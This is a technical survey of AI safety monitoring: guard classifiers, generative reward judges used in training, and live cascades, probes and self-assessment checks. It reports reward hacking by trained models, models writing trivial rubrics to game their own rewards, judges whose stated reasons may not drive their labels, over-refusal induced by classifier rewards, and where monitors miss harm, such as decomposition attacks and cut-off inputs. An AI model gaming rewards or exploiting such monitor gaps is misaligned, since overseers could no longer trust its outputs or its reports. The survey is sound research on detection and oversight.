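The results for the larger encoder don't fit that explanation. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of harmful examples from decomposition attacks, but the larger one missed 11.6%, its lowest miss rate for any type of attack. The SorryBench judge missed 14.8%. The combined answer may often contain enough evidence of harm by itself, though the larger encoder also flagged nearly twice as many examples overall as the SorryBench judge did.

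Giving a guard more of the conversation seems to help. Kang and colleagues tested 14 guards on conversations and on single statements or instructions. Twelve had higher F1 scores on the conversations when the topic was code, and 13 did when it was cybersecurity. Most of these guards give a label without reasoning, so context can also help guards that don't reason.

These results don't cover very long inputs. LeanGuard matched the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner while reading at most 512 tokens, which suggests that the standard test examples are short or contain the important evidence near the beginning. If a response becomes harmful only after several pages, a guard whose input is cut off at 512 tokens will miss it.

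### Can a reviewer trust the written reasons?

Written reasons can help a reviewer find a problem with a safety policy. In an example from NVIDIA, a user asks about supplements for lowering cholesterol. The guard model generates an explanation that the safety policy allows general health and diet advice, then labels the request safe. A developer who disagrees can see which rule to change.

But the stated reason may not have determined the label. Like GSPR and OMNIGUARD, GuardReasoner learned from reasoning written to support known labels. Na ran two tests to see whether the label was decided before the guard finished reasoning.

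For the first test, Na sampled several chains of reasoning for each input and took a majority vote, which changed the final label for only 5.08% of inputs. For the second, Na trained a small probe to predict the label from the model's internal activations at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to activations from earlier points. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

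Both results are consistent with the model deciding before it reasons, but neither proves it. Several chains of reasoning may lead to the same label because they all make the same sound argument. Average certainty could also stay constant while the model becomes more certain about some examples and less certain about others. The Llama model did equally well without reasoning, which is better evidence that reasoning contributes little.

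A more direct test would change the reasoning and keep the input the same. Suppose a guard generates a statement that a response breaks a rule against investment advice. A researcher could replace it with a statement that the rules allow such advice, then have the guard generate the label. If the label stays the same across many such changes, the written reasoning probably has little influence on it. If the label changes, the reasoning does affect it, although the guard's original reasoning might still omit other influences.

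OpenAI says it put no direct training pressure on the reasoning text of gpt-oss-safeguard because it considers it important to understand how the model reaches its decisions. This avoids teaching the model to write reasons that merely look good to a grader, but the model can still invent rules.

Na suggests using a label-only classifier and generating an explanation only on request. That would save computation, but the explanation would come from a separate process and so couldn't show why the classifier made its decision.

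### Speed, cost and adjustable thresholds

Speed matters more when checking responses than when checking requests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that a product can often check a request while the main model starts work. To check a response, the product may have to hold back text that the user is waiting to read.

Jeon and colleagues timed their encoders and Llama Guard 4 on a server with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Processing one conversation at a time, the smaller encoder took a median of 16 milliseconds and Llama Guard took 917. In batches of eight, the encoder processed 245 conversations per second and Llama Guard processed 1.3. At the server's price of $22.03 an hour, a million conversations would cost about $25 with the encoder and $4,700 with Llama Guard.

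The speed gap would probably be smaller with a better setup for Llama Guard. Its throughput barely changed as the batch size rose from 1 to 64, which suggests that it wasn't making good use of the GPUs. The researchers didn't time the prompted judges with the highest F1 scores, so the test doesn't show how much extra time their higher accuracy requires.

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than a reasoning guard, assuming that the reasoning guard reprocesses the whole input for every token it writes. Language models normally store the results of earlier processing, so the real difference should be smaller. The reasoning guard is still slow, even when the total computation is modest, because it has to write its tokens one after another.

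Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured accuracy and latency for specialist guards, moderation services and two prompted gpt-oss models. It reports F1, recall and specificity (the share of safe content that a guard allows). Some guards ran with reasoning both on and off, which makes the effect of reasoning easier to isolate. The accuracy tests used 7,232 user prompts and no responses, so a guard that did well might still be poor at checking responses. NVIDIA was a partner in the project and makes several of the guards, though Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

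Its article concludes that no single guard is best for every product, because products weigh missed harm and false alarms differently. The threshold can also affect a comparison between guards, as Jeon and colleagues' encoders show. The smaller encoder had the higher F1 score, 0.547 against 0.449, but their AUROC values were similar, at 0.939 and 0.929, so the larger encoder was almost as good at ranking harmful examples above harmless ones. At its threshold, the larger encoder flagged 13.4% of all examples, compared with 4.8% for the smaller one. Flagging more examples raised the larger encoder's recall and lowered its precision.

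Reasoning guards can be harder to adjust because their scores cluster near 0 and 1. Na set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless content. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful content, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. In a million exchanges with 1,000 harmful ones, LeanGuard would catch 448 and the reasoning guard 101, each with about 10,000 false alarms.

This is a large difference, and an F1 score at a single threshold wouldn't show it. But the guards differ in architecture as well as reasoning, and Na doesn't report this measure for the Llama model that wrote only labels. Averaging scores from several chains of reasoning might also make a reasoning guard's scores more useful, though it would take several times as much computation.

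### Does moderation need reasoning, or are the tests too easy?

Na suggests that LeanGuard may succeed either because moderation doesn't need written reasoning or because current benchmarks are too easy for it to help. The controlled comparison can't show which explanation is right, because in either case reasoning would make no difference on these benchmarks.

Other results in the paper show that the task was simple. A single number computed from LeanGuard's internal activations separated harmful from harmless content with an AUROC of 0.926. A classifier is enough if most real moderation decisions are this simple, but the result may not apply to harder cases if only the benchmark examples are.

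GuardSet-X and ExpGuard contain harder examples, but examples can be hard for different reasons. A guard may lack specialist knowledge, such as the meaning of "voir dire", and generating more text won't necessarily supply it. Reasoning is more likely to help when the guard has the necessary facts but must combine several conditions.

A test could vary the number of conditions in a safety policy. An easy rule might forbid all investment advice, while a harder one might allow it for professional clients if the response explains the risks and the investment doesn't use borrowed money. For each rule, experts would label pairs of responses that differ in one condition. Researchers would train the same model with and without written reasoning, then test both versions on rules left out of training.

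As the number of conditions in a rule grows, the two versions should stay about equally accurate if moderation doesn't need written reasoning, and the reasoning version should pull ahead if current benchmarks are too easy. The researchers would need to repeat the test with larger models and compare recall at the same false-positive rate. They would also have to confirm that experts agree on the labels, since a rule that experts can't apply consistently would make both versions look inaccurate.

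## How do frontier developers use generative reward models in training?

Developers of several leading models use generative judges to reward work that a program can't check, such as chat and writing, and use rules or software tests for most other tasks. Some also reward safety by giving a language model the safety policy and having it grade each response. The developers give more detail about how these judges work than about how well they perform.

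### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

To train DeepSeek-V4, a family of open models released in 2026, DeepSeek used rules and test cases to reward responses to tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced its scalar reward models with a generative reward model, which scores responses to tasks that come with rubrics.

DeepSeek trains one network both to write responses and to judge them, and reinforcement learning improves the two skills together. Its 2025 judge, DeepSeek-GRM, was a separate model. DeepSeek argues that sharing a network lets the model's reasoning ability carry over to its judgements. It claims that the resulting scores are highly robust and that the judge needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

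DeepSeek describes the method without giving figures to support these claims. It doesn't report how many annotations the judge learned from, how often the judge's verdicts are right, or how well V4 would have done with a scalar reward model. It also leaves out the rubrics and the formula that turns the judge's text into a reward.

Self-judging takes a lot of computation per judgement. V4-Pro, the larger model in the family, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, about six times as many as an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, and it also has to write out its judgement.

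### From specialists to the final model

The judge's rewards affect the final V4 model only indirectly. DeepSeek first uses reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trains one model to imitate all of them, a process called on-policy distillation. According to Lambert, the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash introduced this recipe, and NVIDIA also uses it for its Nemotron models.

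In distillation, the final model writes a response and a specialist calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. NVIDIA uses the difference between the two models' log-probabilities as the advantage:

advantage of a token = log p(token | specialist) − log p(token | final model)

If the final model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.4, the advantage is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. DeepSeek's version compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one the final model generated.

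No judge scores the responses at this stage, so the final model can't learn new ways to exploit one. But if a specialist has already learned to exploit its judge, the final model can pick up the same behavior by imitating the specialist.

### Kimi

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, judged its own responses before DeepSeek-V4 did. It compared them in pairs using several sets of rubrics. One set covered general qualities such as clarity, and another was meant to prevent reward hacking, for example by discouraging responses that open with praise for the user. Human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

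Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks with verifiable rewards, where a program could check which responses were right. If K2 approved a wrong answer in mathematics, training could correct the judgement, and Moonshot aimed for the improvement to carry over to tasks without a right answer. Moonshot acknowledged that its rubrics could favour confident responses even when a question was ambiguous.

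*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a wider use of generative judges, which score chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce things like documents or web pages. The judge's score supplements a verified reward where one exists, so a coding agent can earn one reward for a working program and another for following the user's instructions closely. The judges grade qualities such as relevance, level of detail and visual appeal, and Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the trained model can't learn to satisfy only one.

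The description doesn't name the model behind these judges or report their accuracy, but Moonshot identifies Kimi K2 as the verifier for a narrower task, checking answers to visual puzzles. Moonshot has since published *Kimi K3* (2026), about a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so its current judges may differ.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA has published more about its judges than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and its successive reports show how the design has changed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge far larger than the model it helped train. NVIDIA started with Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and used GRPO to train it as a judge, sampling eight judgements for each of 128 prompts per update. The training data were human preferences from HelpSteer3 and a public chat arena, plus synthetic safety examples.

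*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same Qwen model as a judge. The judge reads the conversation so far, the latest request and two responses. It describes the strengths and weaknesses of each response, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. A model can raise its scores by writing more, so NVIDIA adjusts the rewards for length and adds a bonus for responses that are both short and good.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as the trained models became larger and more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than they were. Judges that reason reduced this problem, but substantial failures remained. When NVIDIA introduced Nano's judge, it cited research that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce reward hacking. Its experience with Ultra suggests that this benefit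 is real but limited.

NVIDIA responded by building a judge from Ultra itself, starting from a version that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. This judge can also read principles written by the developer. It scores and ranks the two responses under each principle, then gives overall scores, which become the reward. After each round of training, NVIDIA tests the chat model for weaknesses and collects data to correct them. If the model starts giving vague answers, for example, a developer can add a principle about precision without retraining the judge.

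The newest report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes three changes. NVIDIA trained a new version of the Ultra judge with a penalty for long reasoning, which made training substantially faster. The reward is now the average of the scores on individual rubrics instead of an overall score. The judge also compares each of the trained model's responses with one written by Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, instead of with each other.

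| Report | Judge | What the judge compares |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Qwen3-235B, trained to judge | Every pair of the model's own responses |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Ultra, trained to judge | Pairs of the model's own responses, in a cycle |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Ultra judge with shorter reasoning | Each response with one from Gemma 4 |

With 16 responses to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 120 judgements. Comparing them in a cycle, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, takes 16, but a response's score can then depend on its neighbours. Comparing every response with the same fixed opponent also takes 16 and avoids this problem. As with *RRC*'s anchors, wins no longer distinguish the responses once they all beat the opponent, although their scores on individual rubrics can still differ.

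NVIDIA tested the result on an internal chat benchmark and describes no experiment that separates the effects of the three changes. It does report that the accuracy of Nano's judge on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose steadily during training.

The generative judge is one of several sources of reward for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another developer's model, checks answers in mathematics and science, and software tests check code. For answering questions about videos and tracking objects in them, NVIDIA chose fixed rules over a language-model judge.

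### Google, StepFun and Shopee

Google has disclosed less about Gemini. In 2025, it wrote that it had trained Gemini 2.5 with both verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards", which it described as more sophisticated and scalable feedback. For safety training, it combined a reward model based on human preferences with a "critic", a prompted model that grades responses against rubrics. Google did not say which model served as the critic or how accurate it was.

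StepFun, a Chinese developer, published one of the few direct comparisons of model-based and rule-based answer checking. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that using a language model to verify science and mathematics answers worked better than using a standard rule-based checker, by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps. Su and colleagues found a similar advantage for a judge with reference answers, but neither result covers tasks without a correct answer.

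For open-ended tasks, StepFun's judge compares each response with a fixed reference and estimates the probability that the response is better. Another judge grades research reports against a rubric, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that the middle grade often didn't match experts' preferences, so it converts the three grades into a reward with two values. It reports that this made learning faster and brought the model closer to what experts wanted.

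Shopee, an online marketplace based in Singapore, froze its judge before using it in training, in contrast to DeepSeek's joint training. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and learned from a fixed set of preferences. Shopee used it to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. When a reference answer is available, a response gets a reward of 1 if the judge considers it at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise. Shopee says the judge clearly beat a baseline on Shopee's own evaluation set, but NVIDIA warns about using a small frozen judge to train a very large model.

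Training a judge before freezing it can still be worthwhile. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing models with 4-billion-parameter judges, either trained on story preferences or used off the shelf. With answer-only judges, the story-writing model's rating peaked at 961 under the trained judge and 476 under the untrained one. With reasoning judges, the trained judge also produced the higher peak, but by step 460 over-optimisation had pulled its model about 40 points below the untrained judge's model.

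### Constitutional AI

Safety training relied on written judgements before most of these systems existed. In December 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model to be harmless using a short list of written principles, called the constitution, instead of human labels of harm.

In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a language model reads a conversation, two possible responses and a principle, and chooses the response that follows the principle better. Anthropic used the model's probabilities for the two responses as preference labels.

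Those labels and human preferences about helpfulness then trained a scalar reward model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The generative judge therefore influenced the reward through its labels but didn't score responses during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4 removes the intermediate scalar model.

Anthropic also tried having the judge reason before it chose. This pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1, as *RRC* later found with other judges, so Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60%. The judge could still decide which response was better, but the limit greatly reduced the score gap that the scalar model learned from an overconfident verdict. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 between the two scores, and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.41.

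*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) places constitutional AI in a line of research that led to "self-rewarding" models, which generate their own training rewards, and "meta-rewarding" models, which also judge their own judgements.

### Grading a response against the safety policy

A constitutional principle may be a single sentence, whereas the judge in deliberative alignment reads detailed rules about the kind of request being answered. OpenAI published deliberative alignment in December 2024 and used it for its o-series reasoning models.

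The first stage creates examples for fine-tuning. A reasoning model receives a request with the relevant part of the safety policy, and writes its reasoning and a response. A judge with access to the same rules scores the result, and OpenAI discards examples with low scores. It then removes the safety policy from the prompts and fine-tunes a model on the remaining examples. The model learns to recall and apply the rules when they aren't in the prompt.

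The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained responds to a new request, the judge grades the response against the relevant rules, and the grade becomes the reward. At this stage, the judge doesn't see the model's reasoning. As with gpt-oss-safeguard, the aim is to avoid teaching the model to write reasons that merely please a grader.

The method requires people to write the safety policy, but not to write or label model responses. OpenAI reports that its models became better at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training and also refused fewer harmless requests. Improvement on both measures is useful evidence because a model can easily improve on one by getting worse on the other. But OpenAI did not train a matching model with a classifier score as the reward, so the results don't show how much the judge's access to the rules contributed.

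The academic paper *SAVeR²* (2026) compares a language model's safety scores with human annotations and finds that explicit scoring guidelines make the scores more accurate. Its reward combines several parts, including non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. Giving one part four times the weight of the others made training unstable and lowered the final results, so even an accurate grader can train a model badly if the developer combines its scores poorly.

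### Using a classifier score instead

A moderation classifier can also supply a safety reward, as Qwen3Guard has done. The reward is the probability the classifier assigns to a response being safe. This takes little compute, but the classifier only measures whether harm is present, while a safety policy can also describe what a good safe response should contain.

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Under the safety policy, the model should name the dangerous combinations and explain the risk, but not how to produce a toxic gas. The scores below are invented, and the advantages are computed from them with the GRPO formula.

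| Response | Classifier's reward | Advantage | Judge's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses briefly | 0.99 | +0.59 | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| Refuses and scolds the user | 0.99 | +0.59 | 0.2 | −0.46 |
| Names the combinations and explains the risk | 0.97 | +0.54 | 1.0 | +1.66 |
| Explains how to produce the gas | 0.05 | −1.73 | 0.0 | −1.00 |

The classifier labels all four responses correctly, but training on its score reinforces both refusals and reinforces the useful answer slightly less than either. Training on the judge's score reinforces only the useful answer. A developer can reduce the classifier's bias towards refusals by adding a separate reward for helpfulness, but then has to decide how much weight to give each reward.

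As in live moderation, a developer can change a judge's safety policy by editing its prompt, while a conventional classifier needs new labelled examples. But if a rule is vague, the model being trained can exploit it.

Safety rubrics written by language models may be too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for agents, compared model-written rubrics with versions in which people had tightened criteria that were too broad or not sensitive enough to safety. Scores from both versions followed similar trends across benign, sensitive and harmful tasks, but the model-written rubrics gave higher scores in most cases.

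### Should a model judge itself?

NVIDIA's experience is the best argument for having a model judge its own responses. If a model can become more capable than a smaller judge during training, using the model itself as the judge keeps the judge equally capable. As the model learns more about law or programming, it can use that knowledge to evaluate responses as well as write them. The developer may also need fewer human labels, because the model has already learned much of what they would teach.

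The main objection to using the model being trained as its own judge is that it may reward its own mistakes. Suppose 10% of its answers to medical questions contain a factual error. A judge with different knowledge might miss a fifth of these, so 2% of all answers would contain an error and still get a high reward. That figure would rise to 8% if the model missed four fifths of its own errors, which might happen because it would be judging them with the same false information that produced them. It may even give correct answers a lower reward, in which case training would make the error more common.

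A judge that changes during training also makes progress harder to measure. If its average score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the responses may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. A developer could check by having the current judge rescore a stored set of old responses. If their scores have risen too, at least part of the apparent progress comes from the judge.

Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge keeps the standard fixed during training, but it doesn't correct any false beliefs the judge shares with the model. NVIDIA's Ultra judge is a separate network from the chat model, so its standard also stays fixed while the chat model trains. But the two models had most of their earlier training in common and may have picked up the same false beliefs there. A judge from another developer should share fewer of them, though many developers train on similar public data and on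 one another's outputs.

A model that writes its own rubrics has another way to make the test easier. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric before its answer and rewards the answer for following that rubric. According to the paper, the model could write a few trivial criteria that almost any answer would meet. If asked to summarize a contract, for example, it could require only that the summary be in English and mention the contract. To prevent this, the method also requires the answer to satisfy a separate reference rubric and uses format rules to discourage rubrics that are too short or repetitive.

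Kimi K2's training on verifiable tasks is a more general safeguard, because the result of a program's check doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. It works best for errors that also appear in verifiable tasks. Practice at checking algebra could make a judge more careful with arithmetic in a business plan, but it's less likely to correct a preference for flattering prose or a false belief about medicine. Developers still need human labels or outside evidence to correct those.

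An experiment could show how much the shared blind spots matter. A developer would train the same starting model three times, with a different judge each time: the model itself, a frozen copy of it, and an equally capable model from another developer. People who didn't know which judge had been used would then compare the responses, and experts would check them for factual errors. DeepSeek and Moonshot have the models to run this test, but their accounts of self-judging don't report one, so the claim that self-judging produces better models rests largely on their own word.

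## How do frontier developers check responses in live use?

Frontier developers combine several checks. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a model that uses more compute examines the few that look suspicious. Some checks run only after the user has received the response.

### What live use demands

In a live product, the check has to produce a decision on every exchange, and each mistake either blocks a legitimate user or lets harmful text through. A judge used during training can run more slowly, and one wrong reward among thousands has little effect.

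Chat products usually display text while the model is still generating it, so a check that waits for the complete response must either delay the text or let harmful text appear first. Checks must also add little computation. If checking adds 23%, a developer needs 123 servers for traffic that 100 could otherwise handle.

### Constitutional classifiers

The 23% figure comes from the first version of constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic published in early 2025. Their constitution is a set of written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates synthetic training examples from the rules, then fine-tunes language models on those examples to work as classifiers.

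Constitutional classifiers have a similar name to constitutional AI, but they learn from examples based on a set of rules instead of reading the rules as they judge.

Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another that read responses without the requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the prototype refused too many harmless requests, but an updated version increased refusals by only 0.38%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the refusals and the 23% overhead made the system less practical to deploy.

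Their successor starts with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request. This helps with responses whose meaning depends on the request, such as "Yes, double the amount." The classifier assesses the request first, then scores the response in batches of tokens as the main model generates them.

The first exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 and cost about 50% more than the older pair of classifiers. Testers who tried to defeat it found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. That is about half the rate, but the difference could be due to chance. If both systems were equally robust, two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses would be in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

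### Making the check cheaper

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade. A small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the smaller one costs a third of a unit, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange

The small classifier accounts for 77% of the system's compute because it runs on every exchange. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient large classifier provided a threefold saving on its own, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

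The researchers set the threshold of the larger of the two classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, because its alarms lead to refusals. They set the smaller classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal tests. Many more false alarms were acceptable from the smaller classifier because each one leads only to a second check.

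A probe then replaced the first check. It adds almost no extra computation because it reads activations that the main model already computes to write the response. It uses the same formula as the probes that Xie and colleagues used as rewards, but it calculates a score at every token.

During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over a window of consecutive tokens, because one suspicious word could produce a high score in a harmless response. If four consecutive tokens have raw scores of −3, −2, 5 and −2, the third token alone would give a probability of 0.99, but the average of −0.5 gives 0.38.

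Training also has to account for harmful exchanges that begin harmlessly, because the probe scores every token but each label covers a whole exchange. A weighted loss concentrates training on the tokens most relevant to the harm, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic, and a second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

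| Version | Extra computation | Share of live traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23% | 0.38% |
| 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% |

The 1% figure comes from Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* and fits the relative compute use in the paper. The exchange classifier used about 1.5 times as much compute as the 2025 system, and the final system used about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Applying those ratios to the 2025 system's 23% gives 23% × 1.5 / 40 ≈ 0.9%.

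The new version would flag about 500 of every million exchanges, compared with 3,800 for the old one. Cunningham and colleagues measured the new rate by running the system on live traffic in a shadow deployment, where its flags had no effect on users. But a low flag rate doesn't show recall, the share of harmful exchanges caught, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of 0%. The evidence on recall comes from more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, in which no single approach got fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The rules cover only a narrow group of weapons, so a classifier for every kind of misuse would probably flag more.

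Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a classifier that reuses most of the main model's computation and adds only one layer. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computation. The researchers cautioned that people should try to defeat such a classifier before trusting its test scores.

Google researchers have studied the same design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and rejected most of the negative examples. It also cites a finding that a probe backed by a language-model classifier keeps most of that classifier's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

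### What happens after a flag

Developers can send a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. When the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers and Anthropic tells the user, according to the launch post quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

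A false alarm therefore gives the user a lower-quality answer instead of none, but it can still be a nuisance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

Ordinary users meet the fallback less often. Anthropic's early figure was fewer than 5% of sessions, according to the trade site Tech Jack Solutions, and nobody outside Anthropic had verified it. This figure is hard to compare directly with 0.05% of exchanges, because a session contains many exchanges and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. If a session had 20 exchanges, each with an independent 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 5% of sessions would include at least one.

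These figures don't apply when a developer switches the classifiers off. The Next Web reported in an article about Anthropic's bioweapon filters that the company did this for 133 million conversations with contractors.

### OpenAI's fast classifiers and Safety Reasoner

In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out content on the subject. Safety Reasoner, the internal model behind gpt-oss-safeguard, then reviews that content against the safety policy.

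The small classifiers have a simpler task than a normal moderation classifier because they only detect whether an exchange is about biology. Safety Reasoner classifies the exchange as a student's question or a dangerous one. It sorts the main model's output into detailed categories, and the category determines how the product responds. OpenAI describes this as part of the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, so its newer models may use a different arrangement.

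Safety Reasoner evaluates images and Sora 2 videos step by step as they are generated and can block them before they are complete.

A written safety policy lets OpenAI change its rules after a launch. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, new models often start with stricter rules and more computation to apply them carefully. OpenAI then adjusts the rules as it learns how people use the model.

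This flexibility can require a lot of computation. In some OpenAI launches, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computation, or 19 units for every 100 used for everything else. Anthropic's 1% is much lower, but it covers a narrower set of harms, and OpenAI's figure is a maximum.

On standard moderation tests, Safety Reasoner has little advantage over the open models derived from it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 score of 82.8% for Safety Reasoner on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and 82.9% for both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. On ToxicChat, Safety Reasoner scores 81.3% and the smaller open model scores 79.9%. These tests cover standard harms and don't measure the combined system of fast classifiers and Safety Reasoner.

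### A cascade in numbers

Cascades can greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of one million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, a single classifier flagged 10,890 exchanges, of which 900 were harmful. Suppose a second judge with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate examines everything the classifier flagged.

- harmful exchanges still flagged: 900 × 0.95 = 855
- harmless exchanges still flagged: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500
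- precision: 855 / (855 + 500) = 63%
- overall recall: 855 / 1,000 = 85.5%

| System | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Second judge alone, on all traffic | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Cascade | 855 | 500 | 63% |

The second judge would do badly by itself, because it would wrongly flag 5% of the 999,000 harmless exchanges, or about 50,000. The cascade is precise because it flags an exchange only when both systems do. This lowers its recall somewhat, because it misses any harmful exchange that either system misses.

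The second judge examines only 1.1% of traffic. If it cost 50 times as much per exchange as the first classifier, it would add 54% to the first classifier's cost. Running it on all traffic would cost 50 times as much as the first classifier.

A developer who wants more recall can lower the first-stage classifier's threshold. At the lower threshold in the earlier example, the classifier caught 970 harmful exchanges and flagged 39,960 harmless ones. The same second judge would still flag 922 of the harmful exchanges and 1,998 of the harmless ones. Overall recall would rise to 92%, precision would fall to 32%, and the second judge would have to examine about 4% of traffic.

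### Why correlated errors reduce the gain

The second judge is probably less accurate on flagged exchanges than on ordinary ones, but the calculation assumes it is equally accurate on both. The 9,990 harmless exchanges include the ones that look most dangerous, such as a toxicologist's question about a lethal dose or a scene from a crime novel. The judge may get these wrong for the same reasons the classifier did.

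| Second judge's false-positive rate on flagged exchanges | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 63% |
| 20% | 1,998 | 30% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 15% |

A developer should therefore measure the second judge's false-positive rate on exchanges that the first classifier flagged. A test on ordinary conversations could give a rate of 5% or lower and badly overstate the cascade's precision.

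If the judge tends to miss the same harmful exchanges as the classifier, overall recall may stay close to 90%, because few of the exchanges the judge would miss reach it. Recall can't exceed 90%, since the judge never receives the 100 harmful exchanges that the classifier missed.

Two checks are less likely to make the same mistakes if they use different information. Probes use the main model's activations, while separate classifiers use the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two seem to pick up partly different signals, so their second stage uses both.

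### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check Anthropic has added in which the model that wrote the response also judges the conversation. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then generates a five-part assessment: whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

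Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes it as passive monitoring for offline review, while Anthropic's other safeguards handle live blocking. The check has run since June 2026 and now covers a large part of Claude's traffic, on every model released since Fable 5.

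The check adds little computation because Claude reuses its KV cache, the stored results of the computation it has already done on the conversation. Claude only needs to read the short instruction and generate the assessment, while a separate judge would have to process a 10,000-token conversation from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the output is about ten tokens long and that the check adds under 2% to the computation. Ten tokens is too short for most explanations, so this may be an average dominated by harmless conversations with very brief assessments.

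Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in a Bangladeshi newspaper, compares self-assessment's compute overhead with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguard and up to 16% for OpenAI's. The newer constitutional classifiers add only about 1%, slightly less than self-assessment, but self-assessment is a much broader check.

Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two stages, much as Li and colleagues trained GSPR. In the first stage, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the safety rules to conversations and wrote assessments for Claude to imitate. The training loss covered only the assessment, so Claude didn't learn to reproduce the harmful requests in the examples. The second stage was reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, the reward depended on whether the format was valid, whether the harm label, category and subcategory were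 correct, whether Claude had recognised a refusal, and how close its priority score was to the stronger model's.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In what seems to be a different test, covering four model sizes, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. The 96% therefore shouldn't be compared directly with Fable 5's 78%.

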